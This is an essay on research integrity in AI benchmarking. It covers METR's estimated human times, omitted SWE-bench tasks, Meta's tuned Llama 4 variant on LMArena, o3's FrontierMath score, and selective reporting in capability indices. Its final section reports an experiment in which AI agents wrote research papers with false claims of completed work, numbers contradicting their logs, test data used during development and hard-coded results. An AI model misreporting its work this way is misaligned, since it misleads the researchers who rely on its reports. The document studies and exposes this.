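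ErnestScribbler raises a similar possibility with the opposite effect. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks are too short, and progress is faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data. Moss says the public data include the average of the successful times for each task, but not the individual times. Publishing the individual times, with an anonymous code for each person, would let outsiders check both arguments.

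In the comments on Transformer, one reader objected that the graph clearly contains some information and suggested that Witkin turn his claims into predictions that METR or another group could test. The reader also cited METR's finding that horizons had grown exponentially in other fields. Witkin replied that many of those horizons rely on annotators' guesses about how long tasks take, and that the graph should not change anyone's views at all. But he conceded that the graph is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering.

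In later tests, removing METR's estimated times, adding noise and counting failures all left the long-run trend nearly unchanged. The graph therefore does contain information about the speed of progress, and Witkin's claim that it contains none is hard to defend. His criticism applies much better to people who quote a single time horizon as if METR had measured it precisely.

### The misconduct definition applied to METR

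American misconduct rules would bind METR only for work with federal funding, but their definitions are still a useful test.

METR ran the models and recorded what they did, so only the human times could involve fabrication. Its researchers supplied the missing times by judgement and called them estimates. Barry's comparison is good evidence that they did not simply invent the numbers. HCAST tasks range from one minute to 30 hours, a factor of 1,800, so invented numbers would rarely fall within a factor of four of the true length.

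Falsification requires a research record that misrepresents what the researchers did. METR's paper and data file disclose the estimates. The word "measured" above the current chart is too strong, but the same page corrects it. The researcher in the Swedish case, by contrast, had not told readers about the imputation. METR's disclosure is easy to overlook, as Witkin's essay suggests, but that is a fault of presentation.

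The evidence on state of mind also favours METR. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which shortened recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. It published Barry's explanation of the error and his estimate that correcting for noise might shorten them further. A reckless researcher, who is indifferent to a known risk of falsification, would have little reason to publish these findings.

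The most awkward fact for METR is that some testers earned more by reporting more hours. Its staff have known this since at least 2025, when they replied to the contributor's post. A tester who reported hours they never worked would be fabricating data. If METR's researchers suspected this and used the hours without checking them, a charge of recklessness would be plausible. But neither the contributor's post nor the replies give an example of a false report.

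The Office of Research Integrity advises committees to check whether errors mostly favour the researcher's hypothesis. The curve-fitting mistake and the noise both made leading models look more capable. Leaving out failed attempts made them look less capable. So did using the geometric mean, because ordinary averages would be about 25% higher, according to Kwa. Researchers who wanted to exaggerate progress would probably have made those last two choices differently.

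The remaining disputes are about method: whom to time, how to pay them, which curve to fit, and how to calculate the intervals. The rules do not count such differences of opinion as misconduct. Using estimated human times is also common in the field. Kwa and colleagues note that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, comes with human estimates of how long each task takes. Treating estimates as exact when calculating an interval is poor statistics, but Kwa and colleagues state what their intervals include. Witkin accuses METR of "misleading science communication" but does not allege that it invented anything.

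If METR had listed its 21 estimates as baselines, the human times, the horizons and the trend would have been the same, but the paper would have reported timed attempts that never took place.

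## Benchmark tables that omit tasks or test a different model

METR fills gaps in its data with estimates. AI companies sometimes omit the missing tasks from their benchmark scores instead, so a score on 477 tasks can appear in a table beside a rival's score on 500. In other cases, a company runs the whole benchmark on a version of the model that it never released to the public. Either practice could amount to falsification if the company does not disclose it.

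### The 23 omitted tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a real fault, and must change the code to fix it. A program then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while the second checks that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit for the task only if the changed code passes every test.

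In April 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1. In a note under the chart, OpenAI explained that it had omitted 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions could not run on its systems, and that the score would be 52.1% if those tasks counted as failures. It listed all 23 in a footnote to the full results.

The omitted tasks can move the score only within narrow limits. GPT-4.1 passed about 260 of the 477 tasks that OpenAI ran. If it would have failed all the others, its score on the full benchmark is

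0.546 × 477 / 500 = 52.1%,

and if it would have passed them all, the score is

(0.546 × 477 + 23) / 500 = 56.7%.

These bounds, which are always 23/500 or 4.6 percentage points apart, require no assumption about the missing tasks. Quoting 54.6% as the score on SWE-bench Verified assumes that GPT-4.1 would have passed the omitted tasks at the same rate as the rest. This has the same effect as filling in each missing result with the mean of the others.

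OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and listed the same 23 tasks in a footnote. It did not give the score with those tasks counted as failures, though readers could calculate it.

| Model | Score on 477 tasks | If it failed the other 23 | If it passed the other 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

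GPT-5's lowest possible score is higher than o3's highest, so the omitted tasks could not have changed which of the two came first.

A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) explained that the company's earlier results covered 477 tasks and that it now reported all 500. In *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*, the technology site Neowin gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8%, which is inside the bounds but 2.1 points below the launch score.

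A score of 72.8% means 364 passes out of 500, compared with about 357 out of 477 at launch. If GPT-5 did equally well on the original 477 tasks both times, it passed only about 7 of the 23 that OpenAI had left out. At its launch pass rate, it would have passed about 17, so the omitted tasks were probably harder than average. The figure of 7 is a rough estimate, because scores vary between runs and OpenAI may have changed other parts of the test.

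A two-point difference can matter when models have similar scores. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks. Someone who compared this with GPT-5's launch score would think GPT-5-Codex was slightly worse, although it scored 1.7 points higher than GPT-5 on the same tasks.

OpenAI disclosed its omissions adequately. It stated how many tasks it had omitted, which ones and why, and for GPT-4.1 it also reported the worst case. Using the same list for both models matters too, because a company that chose its omissions after seeing the results could raise its score. If a model passes 250 of 500 tasks and the company drops 50 of the failures as broken, the score rises from 50% to 55.6%. The main fault in the GPT-4.1 post is the claim that the model "completes 54.6% of tasks", which is true only of the tasks OpenAI ran.

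Other testers have also left tasks out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before moving to all 500. Epoch AI omits 16, typically because their tests need internet access or their software versions conflict. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points and expects a much smaller effect, since models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in another group's tests. It could check this for one model, GPT-5 mini, whose score in that group's results fell from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 tasks.

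### Faults in the tasks that remained

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, for reasons unrelated to the 23 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). Some tests required a specific function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

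OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original programmer's fix for certain tasks, sometimes word for word.

Scores still kept rising, and in September 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests models, ranked Claude Opus 5 first on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97%. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered seriously faulty. Unless Vals AI had repaired the tests, either the model had information about what they required or the faults were easier to overcome than OpenAI's engineers had thought. Either possibility affects the meaning of a score more than omitting 23 tasks did.

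OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

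1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 50% for equal ratings and 64% for a lead of 100 points.

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second on LMArena. The post attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version" but did not say that this version differed from the downloadable one. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's fine print described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality", which researchers soon noticed.

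Two days after the release, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. In the statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (2025), LMArena promised to test the downloadable version and tighten its policies. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. According to the news site The Decoder (2025), the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers in these comparisons.

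Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on LMArena. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on benchmark questions. The Verge noted that Meta had not broken any explicit LMArena rule. Willison told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he could not use the model that received it.

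In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, had told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In April, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta had later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores, and that the version released to the public had not performed as well.

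Of the cases in this section, Llama 4 most resembles falsification by omission. The votes for the experimental version were real, but Meta used them to advertise a different model, much as Schön presented one material's curve as another's. An honest mix-up is hard to believe, because Meta had tuned this version for conversation and labelled it experimental. That label is also Meta's best defence, since it appeared in the same sentence as the score. LeCun's remark suggests that other benchmark scores came from special versions without such a label, which would be harder to defend, but he did not identify them in the quoted comments.

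### Private tests of 27 variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately on LMArena in a single month before the release. They found that LMArena had an unstated policy of letting a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best one's score.

Choosing the best score introduces a bias even if every score is genuine. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that each rating has a standard error of 10 points. By chance, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points above the true value. A company that publishes only this rating has reported a real measurement, but the public can't tell that it was the highest of 27. If the variants differ in quality, the one with the highest rating may also be the best model, but its rating will still tend to be too high.

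Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every result, including those of private variants, and suggested a limit of three variants per company at a time. Several of them worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena accepted some of the criticisms but said some of the numbers were wrong, according to the news site 404 Media.

Withholding 26 of 27 scores can mislead readers, so it could count as falsification. Misconduct would still be difficult to establish, because LMArena allowed the practice and several of the largest companies used it. A committee would first have to decide whether the relevant community was AI companies, where private testing was common, or researchers, who would normally expect an author to report how many versions they had tried.

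### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI previewed its o3 model and announced that the model had solved 25% of them. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI's own results, published on April 18, were much lower.

| Date of result | Tester | What was tested | Score |
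|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | preview of o3 | 25%, with a lower bound of about 10% |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | released o3 | about 10% |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | o3 at high reasoning effort, with Python | 15.8% |

The news site BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's, so OpenAI had not hidden it, although the 25% figure was the one that attracted attention.

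Epoch AI suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI used better supporting software, gave the model more computing power, or tested it on an older set of 180 problems instead of the newer set of 290. The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 is 29. If the newer set includes all the older problems, the released o3 solved at most 29 of the original 180, or 16%.

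The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a preview of o3 on its own benchmark, confirmed that the public o3 was a different model. OpenAI said it had "tuned" the released version "for speed", as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

The December figure does not look like falsification, because OpenAI apparently ran the preview, got 25% under favourable conditions and showed a lower figure as well. The problem began when OpenAI gave a different model the same name, because readers in April could reasonably have assumed that the December score applied to the o3 they were using. OpenAI could have prevented this by calling the earlier model "o3 preview" in later comparisons and publishing a new score on the day of release.

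OpenAI avoided the mistake in its August table, which compared GPT-5's 26.3% on FrontierMath with 15.8% for o3, tested with the same tool. If OpenAI had used the December score in place of the 15.8%, GPT-5 would have looked barely better.

OpenAI also had an undisclosed connection to the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. The public learned about the funding only when OpenAI announced o3's record, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Readers needed to know about OpenAI's access to decide how far to trust the result, although access is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions.

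### Reflection 70B and a bug in the scoring code

An error can produce a similar gap between announced and reproduced scores, as an earlier case shows. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce its scores with the version he released. The following month Sahil Chaudhary of Glaive AI, the company that had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem and the evaluation code. He had found a bug in the original code that inflated the scores on two mathematics benchmarks.

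If Chaudhary's account is correct, those two scores were honest errors. The developers were careless to announce a record before checking the code, but carelessness alone is not recklessness under the American rule. Publishing the code was the right way to support the explanation, because others could run it and see whether the bug had the effect he described. Schön had deleted his raw data, so he could not offer a check like this.

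### Scores without a test setup

Two scores for the same model on the same tasks may not be comparable if the testers used different harnesses, instructions or limits on how much text the model could read and write. A harness (also called a scaffold) is the software a model needs to attempt a programming task. It lets the model read files, run commands and submit an answer.

These choices can have a large effect. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, task environments and text limits for SWE-bench Verified, then retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the new setup a new version number and removed older results from its default chart, since readers might otherwise have mistaken better test software for better models.

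OpenAI was less careful that month when it announced that it was dropping the benchmark. It wrote that the best score had risen only "from 74.9% to 80.9%" in six months, and cited this slowdown as a reason to examine the remaining tasks. The sentence contains a link but does not name the models, the harnesses or the number of tasks. The first figure is evidently GPT-5's launch score, which covered 477 tasks. On all 500, GPT-5 had scored 72.8%. If the second figure covers all 500 tasks, the rise on the full set was 8.1 points, not 6.0. Readers can't tell from the post how much of the rise came from a different harness.

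This looks like an oversight. OpenAI had explained the 477 tasks in three earlier posts, and its case against the benchmark rests on the audit, not on the size of the rise. But less than six months after telling readers about the change from 477 tasks to 500, OpenAI compared an old score with a newer one without mentioning the change. Anyone who copies scores from company tables into a capability index can easily make the same mistake many times.

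One remedy is to test every model in the same way. Willison (2026) describes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* how the benchmark's developers did this in February 2026, running the current models with a single small harness. He considered the results notable because the companies had not produced them themselves. A model may do better with software its own developer designed for it, so the results only show how well the models perform with the common harness, but they can be compared directly.

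## Capability indices that combine incomplete benchmark scores

A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Nobody has run every model on every benchmark, so most of the possible scores do not exist. Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it and applies it to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty.

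Many of the gaps have innocent causes. Testers have little reason to run a 2026 model on a 2019 benchmark where it would score nearly 100%, or to run GPT-2 on FrontierMath, where it would score 0%. Epoch AI concentrates on leading models and calls its coverage of smaller ones "spottier". Other gaps may exist because a developer chose not to publish a poor result.

### Comparing models that took different tests

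A simple average of each model's available scores would favour models that had taken only easy tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses item response theory instead, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.

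METR measures difficulty by human completion time, but the ECI infers it from the scores themselves. If models X and Y were tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, Y's results show which benchmark is harder. The ECI can then compare X and Z even though they share no benchmark.

Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead used each benchmark's average score, because more detailed results are unavailable for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

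For the original version of the index, Epoch AI chose the values of C, D and α that brought the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each. Both versions use only existing scores, so nobody has to fill in missing ones.

But once C, D and α are known, the formula implies a score for every empty cell. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 145.4.

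| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model with an index value of 150 and no ARC-AGI result has an implied ARC-AGI score of 72%. Epoch AI plots the expected scores for each benchmark as a curve and the real scores as dots, so readers can tell estimates from measurements.

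The formula does not determine the scale, because adding 10 to every C and D leaves all the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Index values have no meaning by themselves, but according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

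### How withholding a score raises the index

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 2. A model scores 73% on A. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 1, which implies a score of σ(1 − 2) = 27% on B.

The developer has in fact tested the model on B and got 15%, but did not publish the result. That score alone would give a capability of

2 + ln(0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.27.

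Averaging the two estimates gives about 0.63. (Choosing C by least squares, as the original index did, gives about 0.73.) By publishing only A, the developer raises the model's index value from about 0.63 to 1 without reporting any false scores.

The effect is smaller when a model has more results. If four published scores each gave a capability of 1 and the developer withheld a fifth that gave 0.27, the average would rise from 0.85 to 1.

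Withholding scores can also hurt competitors. If several developers publish results on B only when their models do unexpectedly well, B will look easier than it is, with an estimated difficulty of, say, 1.5 instead of 2. An honest developer whose model scores 27% on B would then get an estimated capability of 0.5 instead of 1 from that result.

The 15% is missing not at random, because the developer withheld it for being low. Fitting the formula to the published scores works well only if other known facts, such as a model's age and its other results, explain which scores are missing. A new model's missing score on an old, easy test is usually harmless, since its other results already imply nearly 100%. But here the result on A implied 27% on B, and readers could not tell from the published data that the true score was 15%.

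Bounds like those for OpenAI's 23 omitted tasks are useless here, because the formula converts a score of 0% to an infinitely low capability. A more practical sensitivity analysis would assume that unreported scores are somewhat worse than the implied ones. A score of 17% on B instead of 27% gives a capability of 0.41, and the average of the two estimates is 0.71.

Whether withholding a score amounts to falsification depends on what the developer tells readers. A release post that covers a few benchmarks and doesn't claim to cover more isn't necessarily misleading. It would be much harder to defend a developer that ran ten benchmarks, published the best six and called them its full results. Researchers who include those six scores in an index in good faith have not fabricated or falsified anything, but the model's index score is still too high.

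### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI accepts that developers may publish only their best results and that relying on these alone could bias the index. To reduce this bias, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which it says are reported "regardless of outcome".

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and says the index covers 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. Most of those 14 are older tests, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, that are too easy to show differences between today's leading models. Selective reporting by developers therefore threatens the index values of older and weaker models more than those of leading models. The outside leaderboards may also have gaps, for example if developers can choose whether to submit a model.

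A model needs at least four scores to enter the index. Under the current method, at least four must also lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how capable a model is. Ho and colleagues tried other minimums and got very similar results.

Four scores are enough to calculate an index value, but the result depends on which benchmarks are used. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software engineering. On the software results alone, Fable 5.1 would have led by three points instead of trailing by two. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for leading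 reasoning models.

Epoch AI also adjusts some measured scores. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, so it treats 57% as a perfect score and converts a measured 40% to 70%. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. This is a reasonable way to find the most a model can do, but it favours models tested more often, as with Meta's 27 private variants.

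### Uncertainty and validation

Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval for each AI model, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the model's index value if the statistical model is right. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the November change as a way to justify these ranges better and compare models directly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Claude Fable 5.2 then held the record at 174, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 169. Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

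These probabilities account for noise in the available scores but not for selective reporting. A developer that withheld its worst results could have a narrow interval around an inflated value.

*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies another weakness. The new method cannot use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes it to 99.9%. The choice of replacement score matters because the S-shaped curve relating capability to score is almost flat at the top. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a score of 99% taken alone implies a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 33 points. The effect is smaller in the full calculation, which also uses the model's other results.

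To check the original version, Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicted with the real ones. R², the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But they had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the figures do not show how well it predicts missing ones. A better test would be to hide some known scores, refit the formula and predict the hidden scores, though this would still cover only published results.

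Ho and colleagues also checked the index against METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship between the two measures on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This check is better evidence that the index measures something general, because METR's results were not among the original 38 benchmarks. They are among the current 59, so repeating the comparison now would be partly circular, and METR's estimated human times may slightly affect the ECI.

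The largest errors followed a pattern in which Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. If a Claude model had no GeoBench score, the formula would probably imply one that was too high. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and suggest a version that uses several numbers.

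### Labels for estimated scores

Some indices fill in the missing scores. RankedAGI, a small ranking site, says only about a sixth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks have a real result. It estimates the others from each model's known results, marks them as estimates and gives each one a confidence value. It also gives real results more weight, which is important because the estimates contain no new evidence.

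Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has labelled the overall scores of some models, especially older ones, "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)". Readers can see from the label that the company has not finished its own tests, but not how it arrived at the number. The data feed did not clearly mark these estimates, so people who downloaded the scores could easily have treated them as measured. An estimate needs to keep its label when someone copies it into another table.

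The current version of Artificial Analysis' main index combines only nine evaluations, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* says that the company runs every component benchmark itself for its separate indexes of particular professions. A developer therefore cannot withhold a poor result. But running every test on every model is practical only for a small set of tests, which may soon become too easy for new models. Epoch AI's index covers a much longer period because it can combine older and newer benchmarks.

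METR now has an index too, called MCI. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues has one appendix on the modelling behind MCI and another on estimating task difficulty. METR runs its own evaluations, so to the extent that MCI relies on them, errors in the estimated difficulties are more likely to be a problem than scores withheld by developers.

### Open code and withheld scores

Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the code for the ECI and discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the 2025 paper. Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently. With the code and the published scores, an outsider can change the minimum number of results, try another rule for scores of 100%, or remove the 14 benchmarks that rely on developers' reports. An outsider can also use the code to check the documentation. The overview gives the number of benchmarks as 41, but the list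 generated from the index's current settings has 59.

But open code cannot recover a result that a developer never published. In the example with benchmarks A and B, everyone who reran the calculation would get the same inflated value of 1. Epoch AI's own testing therefore protects against selective reporting better than its openness does. Readers could judge that protection more easily if Epoch AI showed, next to each index value, how many scores went into it and how many of those came from the model's developer. Developers could help by announcing which benchmarks they will report before they run them, since a missing result would then be easy to notice.

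## Estimates and invented results supplied by AI models

METR's researchers estimated the missing human times themselves. Other evaluators have asked AI models for such estimates. Some have had an AI agent (a model with software for running commands over a long task) carry out an experiment and write the paper. A model's estimate needs the same disclosure as a person's, along with evidence that the model estimates well. Papers written by agents are a harder problem because they can contain false results that no person intended.

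### Human completion times from language models

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks, such as training a program to recognise which of five shapes a cloud of points contains. In 2026 its developer calculated time horizons for the benchmark. The developer could not afford to pay people to do the tasks, so he or she asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each task. The prompt described the task, the rules and the available hardware, and included examples of code that had reached various scores.

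The developer then fitted an S-shaped curve like METR's to each tested model's successes and failures, treating the four estimates for each task and score as separate data points. The time horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8 months).

The developer warned readers to treat these results very cautiously, because nobody knows the actual human times. The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. For three tasks, the developer also wrote down personal estimates before looking at the models' answers. These were about a third of the models' estimates for a score of 25%, and about an eighth for a score of 95%.

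Adjusting all the times to match the personal estimates made the horizons three to eight times shorter, which would put Opus 4.6 between 5 and 13 hours. METR's figure for the same model was about 12 hours, but the developer thought the similarity was probably a coincidence. The adjustment also raised the doubling time to 5.7 months, because it shortened the long times more than the short ones.

Asking four models for estimates shows how much they disagree, but not whether they share an error. If all four overestimate how long people take to reach a very high score, a fifth model with similar training will probably overestimate it too. The published interval doesn't account for a shared error, because the developer calculated it by resampling the 17 tasks.

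None of this comes close to misconduct, because the developer labelled the times as predictions by language models and published the prompt, the code and the results. Other people can reproduce the estimates by giving the same prompt to the same models, which they cannot do with estimates based on the judgement of METR's staff. But a reproducible estimate may still be eight times too high.

### Anthropic's 26% estimate

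In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The August figure, up from less than 1% in February, covers work under human supervision and is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure, along with measurements of the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power, as a way for the public to follow progress inside AI companies.

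Someone has to judge whether Claude or a person led a piece of work, so the estimate depends on how well the models' ratings agree with those of people who know the work. An overall agreement rate is not enough, because the two possible mistakes have opposite effects. Let p be the true share of work that Claude led. Let s be the share of Claude-led work that the rater classifies correctly, and f the share of human-led work that it wrongly credits to Claude. Then

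estimated share = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

which gives

p = (estimated share − f) / (s − f).

The error rates in the following table are invented, and show what an estimate of 26% could mean.

| Claude-led work rated correctly (s) | Human-led work credited to Claude (f) | True share led by Claude (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 1% | 28% |
| 70% | 1% | 36% |

The February figure rules out some of these rows if Anthropic used the same method in both months. With f at 10%, the estimate would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing, so f must have been about 1% or less in February. This suggests that the August figure is not a large overestimate. But f could have risen since then, either because Anthropic changed the rating model or because people and Claude now share more of the work, which makes the leader harder to identify.

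### Validating a model's ratings

To make such ratings usable, a company could ask people who know the work to rate a random sample of it without seeing the model's answers. Two people should rate each item, because the model can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. The company could then publish s and f with the sample size, correct the headline figure, and repeat the process whenever it changes the rating model.

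OpenAI compared its automated grader with expert graders on GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI found that the automated grader agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other. OpenAI calls the grader "not a full substitute for industry expert graders".

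Estimated completion times need a different test. An evaluator could ask the model to estimate times for tasks that people have already completed under timed conditions, provided the model has not seen those times. The model would need to beat METR's own estimates, which Barry found were typically within a factor of about four of the true length. Good results on one-hour tasks would still be weak evidence about the model's estimates for month-long tasks.

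Outside evaluators can help if they are free to publish what they find. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems to monitor measurements such as the 26%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of such access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but of the evidence behind them, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers know they cannot check much of the reasoning. Agreement rates between models and people should be easier to publish because they reveal little about the work.

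### The Into the Unknown experiment

Agents that write whole papers supply the measurements as well as the text. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 unsolved research problems. Ten scientists, most linked to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. All the experiments could be done on a computer.

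Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of requirements. One requirement was that the numbers in the new paper must trace to a log of the experiment. The agent had internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times so that it could review and finish its work. Nine agents working on 15 problems produced 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs.

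The researchers used another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge each submission four times against a list of integrity criteria, about 18 on average. A submission passed a criterion if at least three of the four judgements were favourable, and failed the integrity check if it failed any criterion. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the check. GPT-6 Astra's own submissions passed 11 times out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol's 6 times and Claude Opus 5.5's 4 times. None of the other six agents' submissions passed, and no submission from any agent met all the scientists' requirements.

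Many submissions had several kinds of defect, so the rows below overlap.

| Defect | Submissions | Share of all 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its code | 90 | 67% |
| Numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | 63% |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | 50% |
| Test data used during development | 23 | 17% |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 16% |
| Misreported results for the method used as a comparison | 15 | 11% |
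| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 | 1% |

The false claims of completed work are closest to fabrication and resemble Poehlman's reports of visits that never took place. Between 85 and 114 papers contain false claims of work, numbers that contradict the evidence, or both. The most blatant method, typing a result into the code, was very rare.

### Defects that a manuscript does not show

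A referee who read only the papers would have missed many of these defects. In one case, the paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. In another, the paper reported ten repeated runs, but the agent had done nine. Both false numbers are plausible and can be detected only by checking the logs.

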